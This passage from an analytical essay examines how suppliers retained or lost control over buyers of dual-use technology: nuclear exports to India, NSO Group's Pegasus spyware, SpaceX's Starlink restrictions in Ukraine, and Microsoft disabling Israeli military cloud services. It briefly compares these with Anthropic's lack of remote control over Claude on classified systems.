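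A shortage of heavy water slowed India more than any promise had. A finished reactor at Madras sat idle for two years because India lacked heavy water and imports would have come with restrictions. When the reactor started in 1983, India still could not have made enough heavy water itself. Milhollin concludes that India had either secretly bought about 100 tonnes from China or diverted that much from inspected stocks. If he is right, the shortage held India back only until it found a seller with fewer conditions or broke the conditions it had already accepted.

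### Tarapur's fuel

The United States kept more lasting control over the Tarapur power station. It built the station's two reactors in the late 1960s under a 1963 agreement that required inspections as well as a peaceful-use pledge. Unlike CIRUS, they ran on low-enriched uranium, which India could not produce, so the American supplier could refuse each time the station needed fuel.

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, Congress barred US exports of reactor fuel after 1980 to any country without nuclear weapons unless that country opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. US law classed India as a country without nuclear weapons. India refused the inspections and warned that a halt in deliveries would break the 1963 agreement and release India from its own promises, including those about the used fuel at Tarapur, which contained a large amount of plutonium.

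Milhollin thinks India was probably bluffing, but Washington did not find out. In 1982 it arranged for France to take over the deliveries, and the first French shipment arrived in May 1983. India kept the station running without accepting the inspections of its other reactors that Congress had wanted.

France supplied fuel "within the framework" of the 1963 agreement, so the peaceful-use pledge and inspections continued, and the United States still claimed a say over extracting the plutonium. This substitution was unusual because the United States chose its own replacement as supplier and kept most of its conditions.

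*Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), a commentary on an Indian analyst's website, describes the cut-off very differently, saying it left Tarapur "high and dry" in the mid-1970s. That date is too early, and "high and dry" is too strong given the French deliveries. But India had a real grievance, because the United States had promised fuel for 30 years and changed its conditions partway through.

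Milhollin wanted the United States to confront India while it still needed fuel. India claimed all its obligations would end with the agreement in 1993, which would have freed about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium. He argued that American influence shrank every year as the reactors aged, and he expected other suppliers to stay out of a dispute. He was right about the timing but perhaps too hopeful about the suppliers, since China and later Russia sold India fuel for the station after 1993. India kept the station under inspection.

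### Wider inspections and common rules

The 1974 test showed exporters that a seller's conditions would achieve little if the buyer could go to a less careful seller. Seven exporters, including Canada, the United States, France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on common conditions for exports, including inspections for as long as the buyer has the goods. If a buyer breaks its inspection agreement, members are supposed to consult one another and avoid undercutting each other's response.

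Canada also rewrote its own policy. The conditions that Lysyshyn described to Parliament correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

| Weakness in the Indian case | Canada's later condition |
|---|---|
| India promised only "peaceful" use | Uses must be peaceful and non-explosive |
| No international inspection of CIRUS | International inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities, with Canadian inspection as a fallback |
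| Canada could not stop India from extracting plutonium | Canada controls the extraction, storage and later use of plutonium from its exports |
| India copied Canadian designs | The conditions also cover equipment that the buyer makes with Canadian technology or by reverse engineering |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out most of this inspection. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the results with the operator's records, and use cameras and tamper-proof seals to watch what they have measured. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, they inspected only particular facilities. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons must accept "full-scope" inspection, which covers all their nuclear activities. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope inspection a condition of major exports to all countries without nuclear weapons, even those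 outside the treaty.

Inspectors can detect a diversion of plutonium more easily than they can stop one. Milhollin gives the example of an Indian plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Measurements of the plutonium passing through such a plant have an error of at least 1%, and it can reach 10%. Of Tarapur's 1,300 kilograms, 13 to 130 kilograms could therefore disappear undetected. A country could turn extracted plutonium into a bomb within one to three weeks, while the agency might need six months to investigate and report a loss. The US government therefore tried to keep India from extracting the plutonium at all, since used fuel takes far longer to turn into a weapon.

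Full-scope inspection also depended on countries declaring their facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency's members agreed in 1997 to give inspectors more information and wider access.

### The 2008 exemption for India

India never joined the treaty, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. The United States, whose own law had cut off Tarapur's fuel, then led the effort to restore India's access. Washington wanted closer relations with a growing power, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors.

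The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked an exception for India. Several smaller members objected, but on September 6, 2008, all members agreed to one. The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* allows members to sell nuclear goods to India for use in civil facilities under IAEA inspection, "notwithstanding" the paragraphs that would otherwise require full-scope inspection. In return, India made several commitments, including one to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It did not have to open its military reactors to inspectors or give up its weapons.

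Supporters could argue that the old rule had achieved little. India already had nuclear weapons and had not given them up despite 34 years of restrictions. The exemption at least brought more of India's civil reactors under inspection. India's new agreement with the IAEA also closed the gap India had used in 1974, by barring the use of inspected items for "any nuclear explosive device" as well as for weapons.

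Suppliers weakened their own rule by waiving it for India, whose test had led them to organise, after telling other countries that they must accept inspection everywhere if they wanted nuclear trade. Every member had a veto, but this did not protect the rule once the United States, the most powerful member, wanted an exception, because each smaller state would have had to defy Washington over a sale it was not making itself. The waiver overrode a collective restriction, although the members followed the proper procedure and changed the rule openly.

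India had also learned from Tarapur, and it stated in the preamble to its IAEA agreement that it wanted cooperation on a "stable, reliable and predictable basis" (*Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part I*, 2008). In 2010 the United States agreed that India could extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel, but only at two new plants under international inspection, and it still kept the right to suspend its consent.

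Canada signed its own nuclear agreement with India in 2010. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised at the signing that there was "absolutely no scope whatsoever" for India to use nuclear materials or equipment for unintended purposes, according to The Express Tribune's *Canada, India sign landmark nuclear deal*. In 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to supply India with uranium worth C$2.6 billion, The Tribune reports.

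Canada now supplies uranium continuously and inspectors can follow it into civil reactors, so Canada has more control than it had over CIRUS. But India also mines its own uranium. Each tonne Canada delivers to an inspected power station can free a tonne of Indian uranium for reactors that no outsider inspects, without India breaking its promise.

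## Pegasus spyware and its government customers

Pegasus is spyware that lets a government secretly read a person's phone, including encrypted messages, and turn on its microphone and camera. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes it, sells it to government agencies for use against terrorism and serious crime. Customers have also used it to spy on journalists, activists and politicians. NSO says it can shut down any customer's system remotely, which Canada could not do with India's reactor. But NSO can stop misuse this way only if it knows about the misuse and is free to act.

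### Four permissions

A government agency can buy Pegasus only with permission from both NSO and Israel. It must then comply with its contract and its own country's law.

Under the contract terms described in NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), customers may use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crimes, and may not target people for their political opinions. Serious crimes include trafficking, violence and financial crimes, and a government can allege financial crimes against almost any opponent who has run a business or a campaign.

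Before a sale, NSO's compliance staff score the customer's country from 1 to 100, using nine published indices on topics such as press freedom and corruption. NSO raised the minimum score from 20 to 25 in 2021 and keeps a list of 58 countries it will not sell to. A board committee can veto a risky sale, but only one of its five members is an independent director, and the others include NSO's chief executive and top lawyer. NSO says it rejected about 10% of potential new sales between 2021 and 2023 over human rights concerns. At the end of that period it had 56 customers in 31 countries.

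Israel's Ministry of Defense must license both NSO's sales talks and the sale itself, and the buying government signs an end-use assurance addressed to the ministry. The ministry has refused several of NSO's applications. It considers more than human rights, and said in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2021) that its decisions "take into account national security and strategic considerations".

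As a last check, NSO's contracts require customers to get any warrant needed under their own law. Where that law is weak, an independent authority is supposed to approve the surveillance in writing.

NSO and Israel's defense ministry could each veto a sale, but neither approved individual targets. NSO can limit how many phones a customer infects and in which countries, and customers cannot change these settings. Customers choose the targets within those limits, so one with a limit of 50 phones could still infect the phones of 50 journalists.

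### Evidence of misuse

In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes them as numbers that NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. More than 80 journalists worked on the leak for months. The people they identified included 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

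Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 phones for traces of Pegasus and found signs of an infection or attempted infection on 37, whose owners included journalists and activists. This is much stronger evidence of targeting than the list of phone numbers. NSO denied that the list was one of Pegasus targets, and nobody has established what happened to most of the phones on it. The 67 phones were not a random sample, so the rate among them is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. But NSO's objection to the list does not explain the traces found on the 37 phones.

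A separate list, filed later in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, gave the locations of 1,223 people in 51 countries whom NSO's customers had targeted through WhatsApp in 2019, including 456 in Mexico, The Record reports. WhatsApp had counted about 1,400 targets, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The judge kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the damages trial, so the verdict did not establish how many were criminals and how many were critics.

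The misuse continued after these scandals. In September 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed its first case of Pegasus infection that year, in Serbia, according to *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026). The next month, weeks before parliamentary elections, researchers named a prosecutor and a university rector who supported protests among the confirmed and suspected targets there (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

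At the start of December 2026, Polish prosecutors charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that the justice minister accused a former national prosecutor of requesting surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, and receiving weekly reports on his private conversations. The accusation comes from a political rival, but if it is true, Polish law offered little protection, because a senior official responsible for enforcing it had requested the surveillance.

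NSO also cites successes, quoting unnamed Western European customers who thanked it for helping to free hostages and stop a terrorist cell. Such cases are plausible, since criminals use encrypted messages too, but outsiders cannot check them because the customers are secretive.

### Saudi Arabia's expired licence

Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017 for an installation fee of $55 million. In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. Amnesty's Security Lab later found that Pegasus had infected his fiancée's phone a few days after the murder. NSO told Forbidden Stories that its technology "was not used to listen, monitor, track or collect information" about Khashoggi or the relatives the journalists had asked about.

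The New York Times reported in July 2021 that NSO had cancelled its Saudi contract after the murder, then resumed work in 2019 with the Israeli government's encouragement. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom's NSO spyware license* summarises a January 2022 New York Times report on a later interruption. Saudi Arabia's export licence had expired, and Israel's Defense Ministry refused to renew it because of how the Saudis had used Pegasus. Without a licence NSO could not maintain the software, and the Saudi systems began to crash.

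Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then phoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who ordered the ministry to fix the problem. That night a ministry official asked NSO's operations room to switch the Saudi systems back on. The compliance officer on duty refused without a signed licence. When the official explained that the order came from Netanyahu, the officer agreed to accept an email instead. Pegasus was soon running again, and a courier delivered the stamped permit the next morning.

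If this account is right, Netanyahu overrode his own ministry's veto at Saudi Arabia's request. Saudi Arabia could offer in return to let Israeli airliners cross its airspace, which Israel wanted. NSO's officer insisted on paperwork, and NSO had no further objection once it arrived. The expiring licence gave Israel more control than Canada had over a finished reactor, because the software stopped working properly when NSO stopped maintaining it.

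The account depends on unnamed sources who spoke to one newspaper. The Israeli reports summarise that newspaper, so they don't independently confirm its story, and they disagree about the timing. The Times of Israel puts the phone call before the announcement of the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that normalised Israel's relations with several Arab states. Ynet puts the ministry's refusal about a month after Israel signed them. The licence could have helped secure the agreements on the first timeline, but on the second it could only have helped keep the Saudis cooperative afterwards.

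Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered foreign leaders spyware in exchange for political achievements, but it did not deny in that statement that the crown prince called or that Netanyahu had the licence renewed.

There is firmer evidence that any break after the murder was short. At a US court hearing in 2025, NSO's lawyer confirmed that Saudi Arabia was one of the customers behind the 2019 attack on WhatsApp users, according to Courthouse News. That attack took place in May, seven months after Khashoggi's death, so the Saudis had Pegasus again, or still had it, by then. The claim that Israeli leaders wanted them to have it is plausible and detailed, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

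### Six former customers

NSO says it has also cut customers off. It opened 19 investigations into possible misuse between 2021 and 2023 and lost $57 million in revenue by acting against six customers. NSO says in one passage of its 2023 report that it ended its relationship with the six, but in another that it "suspended or terminated" their accounts. A suspended customer may come back, as Saudi Arabia reportedly did.

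NSO does not name the six, so outsiders can't check why they lost access or whether they stayed cut off. The secrecy also makes its denials hard to interpret. When Human Rights Watch asked about an attack on its employee Lama Fakih's phone, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an existing customer had targeted her. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that this did not rule out a former customer.

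Since then NSO has disclosed less. Its January 2026 report announced "a new phase of accountability" but omitted how many customers NSO had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026).

### What NSO could see and stop

NSO describes a kill switch that shuts down a customer's entire Pegasus system and disconnects it from every infected phone. The customer cannot restart it. Anthropic had nothing like this for the copies of Claude on the US military's classified systems.

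NSO says that customers alone operate Pegasus and that it has no real-time view of their targets. A log records what each operator does, including the phones targeted, and the customer can't alter or delete it. But NSO can read the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. A customer that refuses to cooperate may lose access to Pegasus, which gives NSO some bargaining power once it suspects misuse. Most of the allegations NSO received came from journalists, rights groups and other outsiders, including people its customers were spying on.

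NSO has sometimes implied that it could oversee its customers more closely. In 2020 it told a UN expert that it monitored customers' due diligence on an ongoing basis, a statement that Human Rights Watch lists among several conflicting ones. In 2021 it said that if a customer targeted a journalist just for being a journalist, "we would just shut down the system".

Papers from WhatsApp's lawsuit challenged NSO's account more directly, stating that NSO, rather than its customers, "installs and extracts" information from phones. Schneier (2024), in *NSO Group Spies on People on Behalf of Governments*, concluded that NSO's employees run the spyware for their customers. NSO spokesman Gil Lanier repeated that clients alone operate the system and that NSO's employees have no access to the intelligence it gathers.

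The dispute is partly about what it means to "operate" Pegasus. WhatsApp argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and that NSO's technology did the rest. Amnesty, which has analysed NSO's internal documents, says the company runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and relay its data, and monitors customers' systems. This suggests that customers choose the targets and read the results, while NSO runs much of the system in between. NSO's staff might do this without reading stolen messages, but they would almost certainly be able to stop an attack.

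On December 2, 2026, Tusk wrote that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government had collected, a claim that goes beyond the court papers and Amnesty's analysis. NSO did not respond to Starks' requests for comment. However, Amnesty has found evidence that another spyware maker, Intellexa, kept remote access to its customers' systems.

NSO's technical assurances deserve some scepticism. In its 2023 report, the company said it was technologically impossible for Pegasus to do anything on a phone beyond viewing and collecting data. But in September 2024 its head of research and development, Tamir Gazneli, testified that Pegasus could turn on the microphone and camera.

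At the 2025 hearing, NSO's lawyer said of the company's customers and their targets, "They don't want us to know, and we don't want to know." Customers have a legitimate interest in keeping investigations secret, and a supplier that could read everything would be a security risk. But NSO also promised to enforce rules about whom customers could target, and not knowing the targets protected it from having to act on that promise. Its ignorance was partly by design, because it built the product with compartments that keep its staff away from customers' records.

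### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in October 2019. NSO had taken WhatsApp's code apart and built a modified version of the app, which it used to send Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones. NSO redesigned its methods several times as WhatsApp fixed the weaknesses, and it kept sending Pegasus through WhatsApp after the lawsuit began.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and California computer-crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. Hamilton later found the punitive award excessive because it was more than 376 times the compensation. She reduced it to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025).

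The injunction Hamilton granted on the same day, October 17, 2025, mattered more than the damages. It requires NSO to stop making or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, stop creating WhatsApp accounts, and destroy the code it used. Hamilton explained her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). NSO had argued that such an order would "force NSO out of business". Gazneli had answered "this is our business" when asked whether NSO still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security.

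Hamilton could forbid NSO to develop new ways to break into WhatsApp, but she excluded its foreign government customers from the injunction because they were not parties to the case. She therefore could not order the Saudi or Mexican government to stop using Pegasus.

Enforcing the order against NSO has also been difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. A Meta investigator linked 23 new accounts to NSO, partly through their registration patterns and connections to known NSO infrastructure. Meta withheld the details of his methods because spyware makers could use them to avoid detection.

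On October 16, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence, which was not clear and convincing. Rijo (2026) stresses in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now warned that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for fear of revealing its security methods. Still, a judge can't reasonably punish a company on evidence that neither she nor the company's lawyers can examine. Sensitive evidence can be restricted to lawyers, as the names of some of NSO's customers were in this case. But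 Meta would then have to trust NSO's lawyers with its detection methods.

### The US blacklist and Israel's list of buyers

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, after finding that foreign governments had used their products to target officials, journalists and activists. American companies now needed a licence to supply NSO, and the department would normally refuse one. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) calls this policy a "presumption of denial". The department later used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's models. In NSO's case, it restricted what the company could buy but had no power over its sales to other governments.

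The FBI also bought Pegasus and tested it extensively before deciding not to use it, according to the New York Times report on Saudi Arabia.

Israel could restrict the sales directly, since NSO needs an Israeli licence for every sale of Pegasus. In the same month as the blacklisting, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries that could buy its companies' cyber tools from 102 to 37. The countries it removed included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco. A shorter list is probably the most effective outside control on NSO, but the government can lengthen it again or make an exception. If the Saudi account is right, one phone call between leaders was enough to reverse a refusal.

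NSO survived both measures. In October 2025 it confirmed that a group of American investors had acquired a controlling stake, and it soon appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel under President Trump, as executive chairman. By January 2026 it was trying to enter the American market. In June, The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described it as blacklisted. The listing gives the US government some influence over NSO as long as the company wants to sell in the United States, but the government has not published what NSO would have to do to be removed.

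Cutting off an agency's access to Pegasus would not necessarily end its spying. Researchers in Serbia found a variant of another spyware program, NoviSpy, during the same wave of surveillance. If one agency used both, it already had a substitute for Pegasus.

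## Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft's cloud in Israel

Ukraine's armed forces depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. An Israeli military intelligence unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. SpaceX and Microsoft ran the equipment themselves, so either could cut off a military customer in the middle of its work. Anthropic could not do this with the copies of Claude on the US military's classified systems. When SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals in February 2026, Russian units using smuggled ones lost a connection they could not quickly replace. Microsoft disabled the Israeli unit's services in September 2025, but the unit had apparently already moved the recordings.

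### How SpaceX can limit the service

A Starlink terminal is an antenna about the size of a pizza box that connects to SpaceX's satellites in low orbit. SpaceX had more than 7,900 of these satellites by July 2025, according to a Reuters investigation that Insurance Journal (2025) republished. Soldiers can carry a terminal into a trench or mount one on a drone, but it doesn't work without SpaceX's network.

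SpaceX can limit Starlink coverage by area, which is called geofencing. Its internal map divides the ground into hexagonal cells, and terminals in a cell that SpaceX has switched off can't connect. This is crude, because a medical post and an artillery battery in the same cell both lose service.

SpaceX can also accept or reject individual terminals, because each has its own identifiers. To do this well, it needs to know who holds each terminal, which is difficult when volunteers buy them for soldiers and smugglers sell them to the other side. It can also disconnect any terminal that moves faster than a set speed. This affects drones but not command posts, and if the limit is low, it may also cut off ambulances.

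A Starlink terminal's location and speed suggest what someone is using it for but don't prove it. Reuters reported that in September 2022 Musk, worried about nuclear escalation, asked US officials whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink on the battlefield.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov took to Twitter to ask Musk for Starlink. Musk answered within ten hours that the service was active. Ukrainian troops soon used it to talk to commanders, aim artillery and fly drones.

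That September, Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that relied on Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated the service there, and Isaacson withdrew his account, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. In the corrected version, the Ukrainians wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea, and Musk refused when they asked him to enable it for the attack.

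The Washington Post had published an extract from the book, and its own correction, as quoted by The Daily Wire, said that Musk "had already disabled" the coverage before the attack began. The two corrections differ on whether Crimea ever had coverage, but according to both, Musk refused a request and did not cut a connection during the attack.

Musk said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war, according to DW's *Ukraine* (2023). Snopes (2023) points out that he was in effect acknowledging a decision to prevent the attack. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, replied that civilians were dying because Starlink had been unavailable.

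In July 2025, Reuters reported a more drastic decision. Three people familiar with the order said that around September 30, 2022, Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a southern region Ukraine was trying to recapture. Nicolls reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the coverage cells went dark on the company's map.

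Ukrainian drones watching Russian forces lost their connections, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson. A signals specialist remembered an outage of several hours, while a drone expert remembered one of several days.

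SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Musk did not respond to Reuters, though in March 2025 he had written about cutting off Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." Several people at the front experienced the outage, so it is well supported, but its cause is less certain. The drone expert said the signal failed as Ukrainian troops advanced, which would also have happened if Starlink had never covered Russian-held land. But the three people who described the order said coverage had previously extended to Ukraine's border with Russia. If they are right, SpaceX withdrew a service that soldiers were relying on in combat, which is much worse than declining to extend it to Crimea.

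### The drone limits and the Pentagon's contract

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes". SpaceX had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks, but she did not say how. The same month, Fedorov said every terminal in Ukraine was working properly.

Whatever steps SpaceX took did not keep Starlink off attack drones for long. By 2025 Ukraine had fitted Starlink antennas to bomber drones and sea drones, and operators used the connection to steer the drones and check targets on video. Reuters could not establish whether SpaceX had changed its position or was tolerating a use it disliked.

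The US Department of Defense began paying for Ukraine's coverage under an agreement it signed with SpaceX in mid-2023. The terms are secret, but the research firm Quilty Space put the value at $537 million. SpaceX also developed Starshield, a military-grade version of Starlink for government customers that uses the same satellites. The Pentagon is its biggest customer. Ukraine gets access to Starshield through a contract with the US government, which expires in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

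These contracts changed whom Ukraine had to ask. In 2022 it asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea. When it later wanted to use Starlink over Russian territory, its Defence Ministry sought American approval and more than $1 billion in funding, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. A contract should make service more dependable than a billionaire's donation. But Ukraine was not the Pentagon's equal in this arrangement, and Washington gained a way to pressure an ally during a war.

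SpaceX kept a lot of bargaining power. During the 2026 war with Iran, it raised the price of Starlink and argued that the Pentagon should be paying more (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*).

### Smuggled terminals and the approved list

Starlink has no licence to operate in Russia, but Russian forces got thousands of terminals through the black market in Central Asia, according to TechSpot. This bypass lasted for years. Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that Russian troops were using Starlink for communications at fixed positions by the end of 2023.

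SpaceX could not simply switch off Starlink along the front line, because the Ukrainians there needed it too, and terminals smuggled to the Russian side were hard to distinguish from donated ones on the Ukrainian side.

The problem became urgent when Russia began putting terminals on large numbers of drones in December 2025. A satellite link lets an operator steer by live video from much farther away. One Russian unit used such drones against moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, a main Ukrainian supply route, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). On January 26, 2026, a Starlink-connected drone circled over Kyiv for several hours.

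SpaceX and Ukraine responded by imposing a speed limit on terminals in Ukraine. Ukrainian military drones were exempt because they had access to Starshield. Ukraine's government also created a whitelist of approved terminals. Under rules in force since February 2, Ukraine decides which terminals belong on the list and SpaceX blocks the rest. Soldiers register their terminals through DELTA, a military communication platform. Civilians can register theirs at a post office or an administrative service centre, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces* describes the visit as quick and free.

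The whitelist divided the work sensibly. Ukraine could find out who held each terminal, which SpaceX did not know, but it needed SpaceX, which controlled the network, to block a signal. Neither could have removed the Russian users on its own without also cutting off many Ukrainians.

Some Ukrainians lost service anyway. DroneXL (2026) reports that the government had officially bought fewer than half of the estimated 200,000 terminals in the country. Soldiers had bought many of the others or received them from volunteers, and units that were slow to register these terminals were disconnected along with the Russians, though they could apply to get back online.

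The reports from the first days agree that the cut-off hurt Russian forces, though none offers a precise measurement:

| Source | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A source in Ukraine's General Staff | Worse communications and command, and fewer Russian attacks in some areas |
| Institute for the Study of War | Weaker Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines |
| OSW, a Polish research centre | Worse communications, while Russian forces kept advancing in several places |

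bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reports the General Staff's claim. Ukraine had an interest in announcing a success, but the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reached a similar conclusion about supply lines. The cut-off made the Russian offensive harder but did not stop it, and OSW (2026) records Russian gains in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk in the same period.

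Russian soldiers also complained. According to a social media post in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*, some asked the public for donations to buy other radio equipment. The television presenter Vladimir Solovyov suggested attacking the satellites or the factories that make the terminals.

The list depended on accurate registrations, and Khimich reports that a Russian agent managed to register more than 1,000 terminals. SpaceX would have treated each of them as approved, so the method of bypass had shifted from smuggling terminals to registering them. Khimich argues that a service sold openly to civilians cannot reliably exclude military misuse, and that governments must either restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse. The experience in February supports a milder conclusion, since registration kept out many Russian users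 for a time, though not all of them.

### The October 2026 slowdown

On the morning of October 14, 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that its drones were losing their Starshield connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza reported that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day, then rose again. Several operations failed. The limit also affected the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian attack drones, so it weakened Ukraine's defence as well as its strikes.

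The February exemption had made this possible, because Ukraine's fast drones now depended on a special status that someone in the United States could change without affecting anyone else's Starlink service.

It is still unclear who changed it. In The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, two US officials and a Western official said that Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed. At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the November elections. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military or the president. A senior US official said that "no such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether somebody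 else in the White House made one.

Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk himself. Both reports could be right if a White House official asked informally and Musk agreed, but not if the official gave an order that SpaceX had to obey. Only such an order would clearly be an override, and the public evidence does not show which happened.

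The service was working again by October 24, according to *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026). But in November, Zelenskyy told European leaders about new restrictions, according to *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* (Jewett, 2026). On November 17, *Пентагон заперечує* (Костенко, 2026) reported that these restrictions were in their seventh day, despite the Pentagon's denial.

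Moving control to the government therefore did not make the service predictable. In 2022 Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during an outage and got few explanations. In 2026 they called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and a senior Ukrainian official said they were told it was a White House decision. The White House would not confirm this publicly.

### Unit 8200's recordings on Microsoft's cloud

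In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation into Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. They reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store and process vast quantities of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that it was adding more calls every day.

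Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on August 15, nine days after the Guardian's article. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the article and had disabled some services, including specific cloud storage and AI services, for a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

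Smith said Microsoft had not known about the surveillance because it does not look at what its customers store. The Guardian's sources had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Even during the review, Microsoft examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages rather than the unit's files. It found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

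This is a fair explanation of why Microsoft did not know what was in the recordings, since few customers would use a cloud whose owner read their files. But it does not fully explain why Microsoft learned of the problem from a newspaper. Microsoft's own records supported the Guardian's account, and the company could have examined them earlier without breaking any promise to its customer. An intelligence unit's large storage bill proves little, but it is a good reason to ask what the unit is storing. Microsoft also had some warning, because in February the Associated Press had published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of its products, according to The New Arab.

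The press report also gave Unit 8200 time to react. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, according to the Guardian's September article, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the first story.

The recordings probably left Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands before the cut-off, but where they went is not publicly known. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment, and no public evidence shows that Amazon received the recordings. It is also unclear whether the unit found a replacement for Microsoft's AI services.

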